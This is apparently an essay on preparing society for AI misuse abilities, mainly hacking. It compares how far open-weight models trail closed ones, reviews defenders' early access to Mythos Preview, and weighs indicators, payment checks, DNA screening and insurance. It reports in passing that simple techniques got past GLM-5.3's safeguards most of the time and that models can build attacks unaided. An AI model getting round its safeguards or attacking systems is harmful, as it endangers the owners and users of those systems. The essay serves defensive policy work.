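People can prepare for an AI ability even if nobody can stop it from spreading. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of diffusion. For example, companies could phone every new supplier before paying, so that convincing fake invoices do less damage however many people can produce them.

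Toner explains why this approach suits misuse in particular. A policy aimed at the most advanced models can focus on the few organizations that can afford to build them, but a policy aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year as that ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of soil.

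Toner therefore recommends using the adaptation window, or "adaptation buffer", to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new defensive software, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment before an ability becomes widely available. Delaying the release of open models would lengthen the window, and so would forecasting an ability before the first model has it. In a simple form, preparation succeeds if

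time needed to prepare ≤ warning before the first model + time until wide availability.

If banks need 12 months to introduce a new payment check and open models trail the first capable model by six months, someone has to warn the banks six months before that first model appears for the check to be ready when open models catch up. A barrier indicator that starts to change only when the first model appears would be too late.

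### How long the window is

The best-documented part of the window is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai. Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted how many days open models took to reach earlier leading scores. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

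| Estimate | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Leading scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Leading scores, Amazon Ergo | 6 |
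| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Open models lag further behind closed ones on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that public benchmarks overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can train for them. The lag in hacking seems to have shortened from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. AISI warns that its latest result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

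Open models were often far cheaper too. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, cost 28 cents. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with Opus 4.5. But extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed, and DeepSeek's model did much worse than Opus 4.5 on the long simulated attack.

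One of the April models was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which at first only selected defenders could use. In August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, after delaying the release two weeks to test the model's safety with security partners. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. On Epoch's measure, GLM-5.3 matches closed models from before Mythos Preview, so it is probably less capable than Mythos Preview. Even so, defenders had less than five months between the first model with this kind of ability and one that anyone could download.

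### What defenders did with five months

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organizations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model.

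Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 percent. For flaws of every severity, a post on the security mailing list of Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of 97 known fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent.

Anthropic gives some reasons to expect improvement. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. But some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up, and serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix. Companies that used a different Anthropic model on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they did not have to wait for a volunteer. The security expert Bruce Schneier distrusts the open-source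 figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he finds it odd that so few flaws had been fixed and objects that Anthropic will not release the details.

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start only if they can use it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that defenders were denied the best closed model while attackers gained an open one that was nearly as good. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests.

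### The case for gradual change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", take a more optimistic view. They expect AI to change society gradually and think defences against misuse mostly belong outside the model, in places such as email filters. Those defences work whether a new model, a price cut or a hobbyist's software made a crime easier to commit, so nobody has to work out who lowered the barrier.

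Gradual change also gives warning. If invoice fraud doubles each year, banks and insurers can respond to the early losses, whereas a sudden new ability might come without warning. Criminals also need time to adopt new tools.

Defence also gets cheaper, and one fix can protect millions of people. If Mozilla spent $1 million to find and remove a set of flaws in Firefox, the cost would be half a cent for each of the browser's 200 million users. Attackers who relied on those flaws would have to find others. Defenders with early access to leading models can also start looking for flaws months before attackers have a comparable open model.

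The alternative, restricting access to models, may be worse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that misuse is a real risk but notes that controlling nuclear weapons has required decades of diplomacy, constant inspections and even military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, but a downloaded model has no such bottleneck.

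This is a strong case for relying on adaptation, but adaptation requires someone to notice the change and pay for the response. Losses spread over thousands of small companies may not alarm any of them. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the US think tank CNAS, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they need to protect, while an attacker can choose one part. AISI paid $85 for one long run of a leading model. At that price, checking 1,000 systems with one run each would cost a defender $85,000, while an attacker who picked ten would pay $850.

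Coordination is harder still, because a flaw stays open until a maintainer writes the fix, a distributor ships it and the user installs it. The open-source figures suggest that fixes can stall with the maintainer even when someone else has found the flaw for free. Toner concedes that there could be too little time to adapt if several new threats arrived at once, or if a new technique suddenly made existing open models better at hacking. Gradual change is also much less reassuring when the threat is a single biological attack than when it is fraud.

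### Matching the response to the barrier

Faster updates reduce the time attackers have. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) recommends that software makers keep fixes private until they can ship them. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but Epoch's test attacks took less than two days. If fixes become public at random times, attackers need two days to exploit them and users install every update at once, updates every two weeks would leave users exposed for an average of about five days per fix. Weekly updates would cut that average to just under two days, and updates every two days would cut it to zero.

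Payment checks make it harder for criminals to cash out. Anthropic describes how Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, so a company that checks a payment by phone should call a number it already has on file. This case shows that such a check can work, but we can't estimate its success rate from one prevented theft.

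Screening DNA orders helps keep attackers from obtaining materials. Goemans and colleagues note that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. A privately funded buyer could still look for a supplier that doesn't. Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how many screening prevents, so a better test would be to place harmless imitations of suspicious orders and count how many suppliers refuse them.

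Identity checks limit who can use the most capable closed models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. Anthropic also lets verified security professionals work without some of its usual safeguards, which reduces the problem Saxe describes. Neither measure restricts someone who has downloaded GLM-5.3, so identity checks mainly give the other responses time to take effect.

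### What to tie to an indicator

Organizations are more likely to act on an indicator if each decides in advance what it will do when the indicator moves. A developer could promise to reassess the models it already sells whenever the cost of a test attack falls threefold, even if those models have not changed. It could also give more defenders access to its best closed model when an open model completes half the steps of an attack, because the defenders' remaining head start is short.

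Governments could tie money and legal duties to the same results. If the time needed to turn a software fix into an attack fell, they could release funds for volunteer maintainers and shorten the deadline for updating critical infrastructure. If two successive trials showed that AI doubled beginners' success in the laboratory, they could make DNA screening compulsory for every supplier and buyer. So far, governments have mostly given warnings. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a call to action in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. AISI already publishes the lag of open models and the cost of its test tasks, so a government that wanted an indicator could build on those figures.

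Insurers could change their premiums. Suppose a company receives 100 fake invoices a year, one in a thousand succeeds and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is $5,000 a year. If a fall in cost triples the number of attempts, the expected loss rises to $15,000. If phone checks then cut the success rate to one in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $1,500. An insurer that followed the indicator could offer a large discount for phone checks before the extra claims arrived, which would give even a company that had never heard of the indicator a reason to use them.

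Insurance would do little for victims who have no policy, such as a person whose anonymous account is exposed. It also works badly for epidemics, because so many policyholders would claim at once that an insurer might be unable to pay. Governments would therefore have to pay for most of the preparation for an epidemic, probably before any indicator gave a clear signal.
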